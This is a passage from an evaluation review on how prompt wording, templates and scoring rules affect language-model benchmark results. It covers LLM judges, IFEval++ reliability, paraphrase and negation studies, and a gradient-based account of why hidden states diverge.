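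Rules for matching written answers can fail too. NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, usually scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and the score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

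If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", precision, recall and the score are all 0.5. The wrong answer "Forty years" would get the same score.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. They scored the models both by the usual rules, such as log-likelihood scoring, and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response and decided whether the answers matched. The difference was clearest for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, which is what random guessing would score on four-option questions, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point.

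Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the rank correlation between templates, averaged over all pairs:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) | 4 open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
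| NarrativeQA | 1 open-weight, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, so the 0.92 on ARC-Challenge means that the order hardly changed. The correlation on GPQA Diamond is much weaker, at 0.50. It rises to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues add the three commercial models, probably because those models are well ahead of the others and easy to rank. Anyone using a benchmark to choose between similar models still has reason to worry about the template.

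On MATH, the usual scoring did as well as the judge. The scoring software simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, so equivalent forms of an answer count as equal. Good scoring rules can therefore remove the artefact without a second model to judge the answers.

Scoring with the judge also reduced the variation for an older model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, where the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. Sclar and colleagues found their 76-point spread in a larger Llama-2 model on other tasks, so this result doesn't directly correct their figure, but it does give some reason to question extreme spreads in that family.

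### When the format is part of the task

Hua and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. Five of their 12 multiple-choice templates specify how the reply should be worded, but a model that ignored this could still get full marks. Their results therefore measure whether a model finds the right answer under different wordings, but provide little evidence of whether it follows the rest of the instruction. Log-likelihood scoring doesn't measure that either.

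A person reading the reply can usually use "I'd go with B" as easily as "Answer: B". But a program that searches for the text "Answer:" finds nothing in the first reply and may stop or pass an empty field to the next program. A lenient judge that accepts both replies would hide this failure. Similarly, a newspaper's page layout may have room for only a 50-word summary, so a 60-word one wouldn't fit even if a judge rated it highly.

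Whether a wrong format counts as an error thus depends on who or what will use the output. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much models' results vary between runs, notes that prompts may not specify the answer format and that parsers, the programs that extract answers, may fail on harmless variation. The test is at fault in such cases, unless the prompt specified a format and the model didn't follow it, which is the model's error.

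When researchers can run a model's output, they don't have to choose between rigid matching and a lenient judge to score it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a direct response to Hua and colleagues, compares two ways of writing the same theory in a prompt from which a model builds a program. Both prompts require the same strict output language, and the researchers run the resulting programs on fixed numerical tests. This removes the doubt about scoring, but the researchers concede that any difference between the two versions could come purely from the wording around the theory.

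### Steady averages and changing answers

Individual answers changed while the averages stayed steady, as in the four-question example above. For *Flaw or Artifact?*, three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. That share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

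Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is fair for ARC-Challenge, since one deviation in 12 is enough to count a question as changed, but it is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond, where nearly half of the questions changed. Gemma-2 probably guesses at many of these graduate-level questions, and a guess may depend on whether the options have letters or numbers. But a user who asks a hard question can't tell that the answer is a guess.

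The measure also counts a question as stable if the model always gets it wrong. This matters on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where GPT-4.1-mini had identical results on 88% of the questions. In a later test by other researchers, the same model answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly. If its accuracy was similar here, it got at least 72% of the questions wrong every time. The template would then have changed the result for at least two in five of the questions it answered correctly at least once, though this figure is rough because the sample was only 50.

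Those templates left the question itself unchanged. For SimpleQA, they only added a sentence before it, such as an appeal to the model's inner detective. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions themselves and provides the strongest evidence against treating sensitivity as an artefact. The researchers tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems, with free-form answers and deterministic decoding, which removes random choice from the output. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then used a judge and a separate textual entailment model to check that both versions asked for the same thing.

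Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but results on individual questions changed much more. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took the most common result across all versions of each question. Yet the most common result differed from the original one for 16.5% of the questions, and the result varied between versions for 30.8%. Across all models and benchmarks, these two figures reached 23% and 47%.

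Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no attempt. On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues used a third label for responses that don't attempt an answer. GPT-3.5 changed its result on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but it answered only 9.1% correctly with the original wording and 6.8% when scored by its most common result. Changes to or from a correct answer could therefore account for at most 15.9% of questions, even if the two groups of correct answers didn't overlap. At least 5.9% must have changed between a wrong answer and no attempt.

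Some paraphrases may also have altered the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two versions asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but a single faulty paraphrase can make a set of results conflict. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, which ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. A small share of faulty paraphrases would produce roughly this kind of uniform loss. But Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged, and faulty paraphrases can't easily explain cases where the most common result across paraphrases differs from the result for the original wording.

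Rewording the answer options also produces changes that partly cancel out. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording turned 102 wrong answers on ARC-Easy into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones, so the score fell by only 1.9 points even though roughly a tenth of the answers changed. These changes are partly due to the scoring, because comparing the probabilities of whole options favours those with more natural phrasing.

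Choosing a prompt for its accuracy doesn't ensure that it is stable. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested prompts for extracting information from medical records with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often paraphrasing them changed the model's answers.

### Telling chance from wording

The software that runs a language model normally draws each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, or to an adjusted version of them. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly on 80% of runs with wording A and on 60% with wording B. If a researcher runs each wording once, the two results will disagree 44% of the time:

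0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

If two wordings each succeed on 70% of runs, one run of each will still give different results 42% of the time, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of wording from a single comparison.

Repeated runs make it possible to split the variance within the question. The average success rate is 0.7, and the two parts are

wording: ((0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.6 − 0.7)²) / 2 = 0.01

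chance: (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.20.

So chance accounts for about 95% of the variation, even though the wording has a real effect of 20 points. Romanou and colleagues could not separate the two with single runs. Separating them can take many runs on one question. With 20 runs of each wording, the standard error of the difference is 14 points, too large to establish a 20-point effect. With 100 runs, it falls to about 6. Researchers usually spread the runs over many questions instead, which measures the average effect but doesn't identify which questions are sensitive to wording.

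Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, takes less computation than averaging over many runs, but it can make small effects look large. If a new wording lowers the probability of the correct answer from 51% to 49%, greedy decoding changes the result from always right to always wrong, whereas a user with random sampling would barely notice the difference. Hua and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues both used deterministic output, so sampling should not explain the changes they found, but the size of those changes may be exaggerated in this way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that lowering the randomness can change a model's average score, while averaging over many runs leaves the expected score the same. Commercial services can also return different outputs for the same prompt even with the randomness set to zero.

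The clearest separation of chance from wording comes from research on LLM judges. If judges are to replace rigid scoring, as Hua and colleagues recommend, it matters whether a judge's own verdict depends on how the researcher phrases its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up this question in reply to them. They gave 25 judges 880 items and asked for each verdict four times, twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. One factuality instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct", and its counterpart whether the statement was "accurate". The effect of rewording is then

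agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording.

Two models that judged how well summaries hold together show why it matters to subtract the disagreement that occurs even when the prompt is unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the same rating under both wordings for 66.8% of summaries, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 61.6%. With an identical prompt, Llama 3 repeated its rating every time, while DeepSeek's model did so for only 67.0% of summaries. Rewording therefore reduced agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama 3 and 5.4 for DeepSeek's model. The second figure may still be too low, because when a judge's ratings often change under an identical prompt, there is little agreement left for rewording to reduce. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues leave a judge out of the pooled result for a task if it repeats its own ratings less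 than 90% of the time.

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, 5.7 when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Recent judges were also affected, with agreement falling by 18.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the summaries. The researchers treated judges from the same company as related evidence, since they probably share training data and methods. After this correction, only the effects for summaries and factual statements clearly exceeded the two-point threshold they had set for a meaningful effect.

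This weakens the case for judges in general more than it weakens Hua and colleagues' use of one. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it, which is easier than rating a summary. Its verdicts agreed closely with people's on five of the six benchmarks, but less well on NarrativeQA. When they tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results barely changed, except that the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.5 points, compared with 2.0 when it judged its own answers.

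Researchers disagree about how much repeated runs reduce uncertainty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed five runs of 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that repetition could narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by at most 14%. Most of the uncertainty came from having only 99 problems. Wang, by contrast, found that randomness in the answers was typically the larger source of uncertainty. For two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems, he calculates that the scores must differ by at least 11 points to be significant if they are treated as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

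The two results address different questions. The programming study estimates how well one model would do on new problems, and repeating the old problems helps little with that. Wang compares two models on the same problems, so the difficulty of the problems largely cancels out and the randomness of the answers remains. A test of two wordings is a similar comparison, but the two sides have even more in common because the model is also the same. Repetition should therefore help most in tests of wording, which seldom include it. Many of the differences in the previous section were only a few points, and chance can produce differences of that size on a small benchmark with one run.

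However, more runs can't correct a bad scoring rule. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging reduces error from the choice of items, the choice of prompt wording and the variation between runs, but repeating the test doesn't reduce error from the choice of model, temperature or scoring method. Running the test a thousand times with log-likelihood scoring would only have given a more precise estimate of Gemma-2's 25%.

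### Do people also react to wording?

Survey designers have long known that the wording of a question affects people's answers. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open-weight models the same instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. They wrote each instruction in ten versions and, for every text and version, collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model. They measured how much the distribution of answers under each new version differed from the distribution under the original, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

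The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Chance is a likelier explanation for this gap than greater sensitivity in people, because two groups of ten people will differ noticeably even if they read the same instruction. The variation between versions is more informative. People reacted about equally to every version (standard deviation 0.03), while models reacted strongly to some and weakly to others (0.14). However, Li and colleagues had chosen several versions because they produced especially large or small changes in the models' answers, which must have widened the models' range.

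Both people and models changed their answers when the researchers replaced the set of labels or its format, for example by asking for a rating from 1 to 7 instead of offering five verbal labels. This is hardly a defect, since a different scale requires a different answer. Typos and reversed label order affected people less than models. Still, reversing the labels significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and one misspelt set of labels significantly changed their ratings of emotions. Replacing a conjunction with a synonym or putting the labels in capitals had no significant effect on people in either task.

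The answers in both tasks are matters of opinion, so a changed answer is not necessarily worse. Li and colleagues call for the same comparison on more objective tasks, where it could show whether rewording also makes people fail more often.

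## Does a model keep to a requirement put in other words?

Most of the studies so far tested whether a model still finds the right answer when the wording changes, not whether it still meets requirements on the form of the response, such as our 50-word limit. When code can check such a requirement, most of the doubts about scoring disappear.

### IFEval and cousin prompts

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts, each with a task and one or more constraints. The 25 kinds of constraint include a minimum number of words, a reply entirely in lowercase, a title in double angle brackets and an answer only in Korean. One prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about how to get a good night's sleep. Code checks only whether a response meets the constraints. Under the strict scoring that several developers use, a response passes only if it meets every constraint in its prompt.

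By 2025 the best models scored close to the maximum, and GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* whether such models would do as well on slightly different prompts.

They began with word limits, turning 48 IFEval prompts into templates in which the number of words and the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") could vary. With 76 lengths from 50 to 800 words, this gave 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts, which they ran on Qwen3-8B. Success rose and fell sharply between neighbouring lengths, especially for "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many of the prompts, even though any response short enough for the first limit also meets the second. This can happen because the model writes a new response to the changed prompt, and that response may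 be longer. Qwen3-32B was unstable in the same way.

Dong and colleagues then built IFEval++, which adds nine cousin prompts to each original. Cousin prompts ask for nearly the same thing. A language model wrote three of each kind:

- A rewording keeps the task and the constraints. The blog prompt becomes a request for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words on the best strategies for sleep.
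- An added requirement is compatible with the original ones, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The code still checks only the original constraints.
- A changed requirement replaces "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words", and the code checks the new version. If a constraint has nothing to adjust, such as a reply in JSON (a strict data format that programs can read), the task changes instead.

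Only the rewordings leave the whole request the same, so only they test prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Some of the other cousin prompts are also harder than the originals. For example, "around" was the hardest relation in the test of word limits.

A model that rewrites prompts can introduce errors, such as a requirement that contradicts another. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check every cousin prompt, giving it the scoring code so that it could compare the prompt's requirements with what the code would test. The checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberate errors in a trial, though accidental errors may be harder to spot. They also corrected flaws in IFEval. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times while the code required fewer than six, and another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

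The score for a group of k cousin prompts is

reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise,

and a model's result is the average over the 541 groups. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With k = 10, a model that passes nine of the ten prompts gets the same zero as one that passes none. The measure is therefore more relevant to a developer whose software sends many variants of a request than to a user who sends one.

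### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives results for five of them, in per cent. The three middle columns are for groups of four prompts, each with an original and its three cousins of one kind.

| Model | Original prompts | Reworded (4) | Requirement added (4) | Requirement or task changed (4) | All ten | Relative drop |
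|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a performance drop of up to 61.8%. That is the relative drop for the weakest model, equal to about 36 percentage points, and most of the cousin prompts behind it add or change something rather than only reword the original. Rewording alone caused the smallest drop for all five models. GPT-5 passed all four versions in 90.4% of groups, 5.5 points below its accuracy on the original prompts, and Llama 3.3 lost only 3.2 points.

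Accuracy on the original prompts did not fully predict reliability. Gemma 3 ranked 17th among the open-weight models on IFEval but seventh on IFEval++. Reliability also differed between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 57.1% on all ten prompts, while its successor scored 71.0%.

The losses also depended on the constraint. Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six strong models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models supplied a title in 99.1% of single responses, and in all ten responses of a group for 96.0% of groups. For replies entirely in capitals, these figures were 79.7% and 38.7%, and for JSON 92.5% and 56.8%. Models differed most on word limits, where GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. Some of these categories are small. JSON seems to have had only 17 groups, since each model's score for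 whole groups is a multiple of one seventeenth.

### Are the failures independent?

Ten successes in a row are harder to achieve than one, even if the wording has no effect. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.658

of the groups. It actually passed all ten in 0.784 of them, so its failures must gather in certain groups. The pattern is stronger for weaker models. Independent failures would leave Llama 3.3 with 0.439 instead of the observed 0.710, and GPT-3.5-turbo with 0.008 instead of 0.279. The calculation assumes that the cousins are as easy as the originals. If they are harder, independence would predict even lower scores, and the clustering must be stronger.

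Counting the failures makes this more concrete. If GPT-5 failed 4.1% of all 5,410 prompts, it failed about 222 times. These failures fell in 117 groups, an average of 1.9 per group, whereas independent failures would have affected about 185 groups. So GPT-5 handled every version of most requests, and a minority of requests were fragile. (A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of two smaller models predicted failures moderately better than chance.)

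Chance accounts for some of the loss too. For four models, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling and counted how often all ten responses passed:

| Model | One response | Same prompt, all ten runs | Ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
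| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Cousin prompts lowered the score by 12 to 18 points more than repetition did. But this doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because six of the nine cousins add or change something besides the wording. The cousin prompts also used greedy decoding, which removes most of the randomness that the repeated runs were meant to measure. Llama 3.3 lost 3.2 points over four reworded prompts and 6.5 points over ten runs of the same prompt. These losses aren't directly comparable because the numbers of responses differ, but rewording alone may have no more effect than chance.

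### Strict formats

In 2026, Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, gave eight open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 4,000 short news items to sort into four topics. The reply had to contain a JSON object with three fields: the topic, a passage of five to ten words copied from the item, and three short phrases copied from it. The researchers wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each prompt three times. This table gives the percentage of valid replies for four of the models:

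| Model | Base prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.3 | 0.7 | 58.0 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 51.0 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 44.7 |
| Hermes 3, 8 billion | 40.5 | 40.2 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 40.8 |

Qwen2.5 chose the same topic under the base prompt and paraphrase 1 for 94.1% of the items, yet almost none of its replies to paraphrase 1 were valid. Chance can't explain this, because 91.4% of the items had the same result, valid or invalid, in all three runs of the base prompt.

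But two of the paraphrases also left out part of the requirement. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 say that the three phrases must form a list, while paraphrases 1 and 3 ask only for three distinct phrases. Qwen2.5 failed on exactly the two versions that don't mention a list. In the failed reply that the paper prints, the three phrases lack the brackets that JSON requires around a list. A programmer would have inferred the list, so this is still a weakness, but the missing word "list" probably explains much of Qwen2.5's failure. It doesn't explain Llama 3's results, which were poor with paraphrase 2 and fairly good with paraphrase 3.

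Even the valid replies often broke one of the rules. All four prompts forbade any text outside the JSON object, but replies that included such text could still count as valid. No model produced JSON alone in more than 15.4% of its replies to any prompt.

Lim and Lim tested a much simpler requirement in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2026). They gave 20 instruction-tuned open-weight models MMLU questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told the models to respond with only the letter, number or Roman numeral. A reply counted as correct only if it was exactly the right symbol. Average accuracy was 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 80.60% with numbers to 8.40% with Roman numerals, so lack of knowledge can't be the reason. Ten models scored below random guessing with Roman numerals. Others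 had no such trouble, such as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which scored between 71% and 73% with all three kinds of label.

Many of the failures were numbers given in place of the requested symbol. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, 98.81% of replies were permitted labels when the options were numbered, compared with 51.22% for letters and 44.12% for Roman numerals. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers in place of the requested symbols, 13 models gave acceptable replies more than 80% of the time, up from seven. The instruction still had some effect, since removing it lowered accuracy with Roman numerals on MMLU by another 10.84 points in the 17 models that Lim and Lim tested without it.

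These failures differ from the scoring artefacts that Hua and colleagues described, because the prompt asked for one symbol and the models often gave another. But exact matching would presumably also reject an answer of "B." because of the full stop. The researchers compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which may have made them less accurate, and tested the largest on only 5% of the questions.

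### Changes that should alter the response

A model that gave the same response whatever the prompt asked for would do very well on a test that rewards unchanged answers, so researchers also need to check whether responses change when the task does. Webson and Pavlick saw early signs of a problem: their models did about as well with misleading templates as with sensible ones.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for the same fault in newer models. They took 50 LeetCode programming problems and edited each one up to ten times. In one series, Claude Sonnet 4 changed a single word at each step to alter the task, for example from "max" to "min". In another, it replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms. In a third, the researchers deleted part of the text at each step. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 11,853 programs, which the researchers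 ran on the original problem's tests. If a program still passed, they took this to mean that the model had solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

When the prompt kept the original problem's function name, 46% of the programs written after word changes still passed the old tests. The paper counts the other 54% as having adapted. This probably overstates how often the models adapted, because broken programs would also fail the old tests, and about 8–15% of programs failed before any edit. The edits also accumulated from step to step, so the 54% includes prompts with several changed words, although the abstract presents it as the effect of changing one. For most of the models without extended reasoning, fewer than 30% of programs still passed the old tests by the tenth step.

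Other features of the design make the models look worse. Some edited problems may have had the same correct answers as the originals. The function name still described the old task, so it could refer to a maximum when the text described a minimum. When the researchers replaced the name with the neutral word "solved", the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. At least some of the apparent neglect of the edits therefore came from the conflict between the name and the text.

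The other two series suggest that the models recognised familiar puzzles. When the researchers kept the function name but deleted most of the description, about 85% of programs still passed. The paper puts the deleted share at 90%, but it also says that each step removed a tenth of the remaining tokens, and ten such steps would leave about 35%. When the researchers substituted technical terms, 56% of programs still passed. One problem is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". When "characters" became "phonemes", all six models still split the text at the spaces. This is hard to fault, since a person might also take "phonemes" for a mistake.

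### Negation

A single "not" can reverse an instruction. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, compared negation with 12 other kinds of small edit, with about 100 edited items for each kind and benchmark. GPT-4o made the edits, and the researchers removed items that had become unsolvable and noted where the correct answer had changed. If o is 1 when the model succeeds on the original item and 0 when it fails, and m is the same for the edited item, their score is

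U = (100/N) Σ |m − o|,

the percentage of the N items on which success turned into failure or failure into success. The averages for five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1) were:

| Edit | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Punctuation | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Casual style | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Singaporean English | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Negation | 23.2 | 12.8 |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 10.5 | 2.9 |

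Negation had by far the largest effect on both benchmarks. On IFEval, GPT-5's result changed on 23% of the negated items, about as often as the older models' results did. It did better on GSM8K's math problems, where 7% of its results changed, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Increasing model size helped more with spelling errors than with negation. On GSM8K, the share of Llama 3.1's results that changed with spelling errors fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at 405 billion, while the share that changed with negation fell only from 22% to 18%.

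These figures don't show how often a model overlooks the word "not". Some negations changed the task, possibly making it harder or easier. Others were double negatives that kept the meaning, such as "not unafraid" for "afraid". The score also counts improvements, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it is due to chance. On the mathematical problems, however, Otmakhova and colleagues report that the models failed to account for a reversed premise, and attribute this to memorisation.

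IFEval++ allows a more direct comparison because it includes both requirements to use certain words and requirements to avoid them. The six models in the breakdown by constraint included required keywords in all ten responses for 89.7% of groups, but avoided forbidden words in all ten for only 69.8%. The gap was much smaller for single responses, at 98.0% compared with 94.3%.

A negative phrase that shouldn't change anything can also lower performance. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added "without generating unrelated text" or one of 79 variants to the instructions for MMLU and BIG-bench Hard. The variants replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with nouns common in the FLAN templates, such as "articles" or "questions". The researchers tested three older models tuned on those templates. When they varied both words, average MMLU accuracy fell by 0.8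 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 5.6 for the 11-billion-parameter model and 16.1 for the 20-billion-parameter model.

The effect depended heavily on the noun. In the largest model, phrases ending in "answers" lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points, while those ending in "questions" lowered it by 35.1. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to the FLAN templates. The researchers counted only exact matches as correct, so some of the loss may come from answers in an unexpected form, though the added phrase gave the models no reason to change the form.

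## Why does wording matter to the model?

Overfitting to one set of templates may explain the losses that Suzuki and colleagues measured, but newer models with much broader training also lose accuracy when the wording changes. Researchers have proposed several more general causes, which are compatible because some concern how a model represents a prompt and others how training shapes the model. In a few cases, researchers altered the supposed cause and the effect changed with it, but other explanations are still conjecture.

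### From tokens to hidden states

Two requests with the same meaning can reach a model as different numbers. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A common word such as "words" is usually a single token, while the misspelling "wrods" may break into two or three. Each layer of the network then updates the list at every position, using the positions before it. Researchers call the list at a given layer the hidden state. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the next token.

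Two phrasings of a request are different inputs, and nothing in the design of the network forces them to produce the same output. The outputs match only to the extent that training has led the layers to represent the two phrasings similarly or to disregard the difference. This follows from how the models work, but how well training achieves it is an open question.

Sadrieh reports that Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that prompts cluster in a model's hidden states by shared words rather than meaning. If that holds for our example, "summarise this in 50 words" is closer to "summarise this in 500 words" than to "give me the gist, fifty words tops". Such clustering would fit the early studies in which models responded to irrelevant changes and overlooked important ones. But it doesn't prove that shared words cause the failures, because a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers,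 and a few of them may be enough to distinguish 50 from 500 even if the rest are nearly the same.

### The model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain mathematically how a difference between hidden states becomes a difference in output. Their derivation has three steps:

1. Choose a layer. The rest of the network is then a function that takes the hidden state h and returns log π(y | h), the log probability of a chosen next token y, such as the letter of the correct option. If two prompts with the same meaning produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁, their outputs differ by Δ = log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀).
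2. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line. Here it gives Δ ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀). The gradient g states how fast the output changes as each number in h₀ changes. The approximation drops a remainder that shrinks with the square of the distance between the hidden states.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. So |Δ| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

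To a first-order approximation, rewording a prompt changes a model's output little if the output depends weakly on the hidden state or if the two wordings produce hidden states that are close together.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gradient was smaller in later layers, but the distance between the hidden states grew from nearly 0 to about 70, so the upper bound rose. The bound also rose across the layers of the other models. In an image classifier that they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart instead of clustering them.

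This conclusion goes further than the measurements support. An upper bound only limits how large a difference could be, and two hidden states can be far apart in a direction that hardly affects the output. The straight-line approximation also works only for nearby points, and these hidden states are no longer close together in the later layers. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too, because Liu and Chu scaled the image features to length 1, so no two of them could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done the same for the language models, where they found a distance of 70. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distances even if the directions stayed equally close. Showing that paraphrases fail to cluster would also require knowing how far apart the hidden states of *different* questions are.

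Liu and Chu also tested the account by running one prompt up to a certain layer, replacing its hidden state with the other prompt's, and then running the remaining layers. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average size of Δ on ARC-Challenge was 2.49 without the replacement, so rewording typically changed the probability of the correct letter by a factor of 12. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the average to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models followed this pattern. The experiment shows that the effect of wording passes through these hidden states. But copying one prompt's hidden state into another should make the outputs more alike even if the prompts mean different things, so this result doesn't explain why paraphrases end up far apart.

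The account predicts that changes that move the hidden state further will be riskier. Typos moved it furthest in most cases, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with equivalents. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking words into different tokens, while a light paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. The pattern agrees with the Brittlebench results for most models. Liu and Chu's paper contradicts itself on whether changing the order of tokens moves the hidden state further than swapping in a synonym. The main text reports that it does, but the appendix reports the opposite for every model.

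In all but two of the models, the template also explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. The scoring artefact that Hua and colleagues identified may account for part of this, because some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others stop after the last option, so the model can begin its reply with something else.

### Phrasings that pull training apart

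A model could learn to treat different phrasings alike if it saw many of them in training, but the phrasings can interfere with one another. Each training example yields a gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each parameter and how strongly. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each template on the same examples while tuning the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. At least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, the figure cited earlier.

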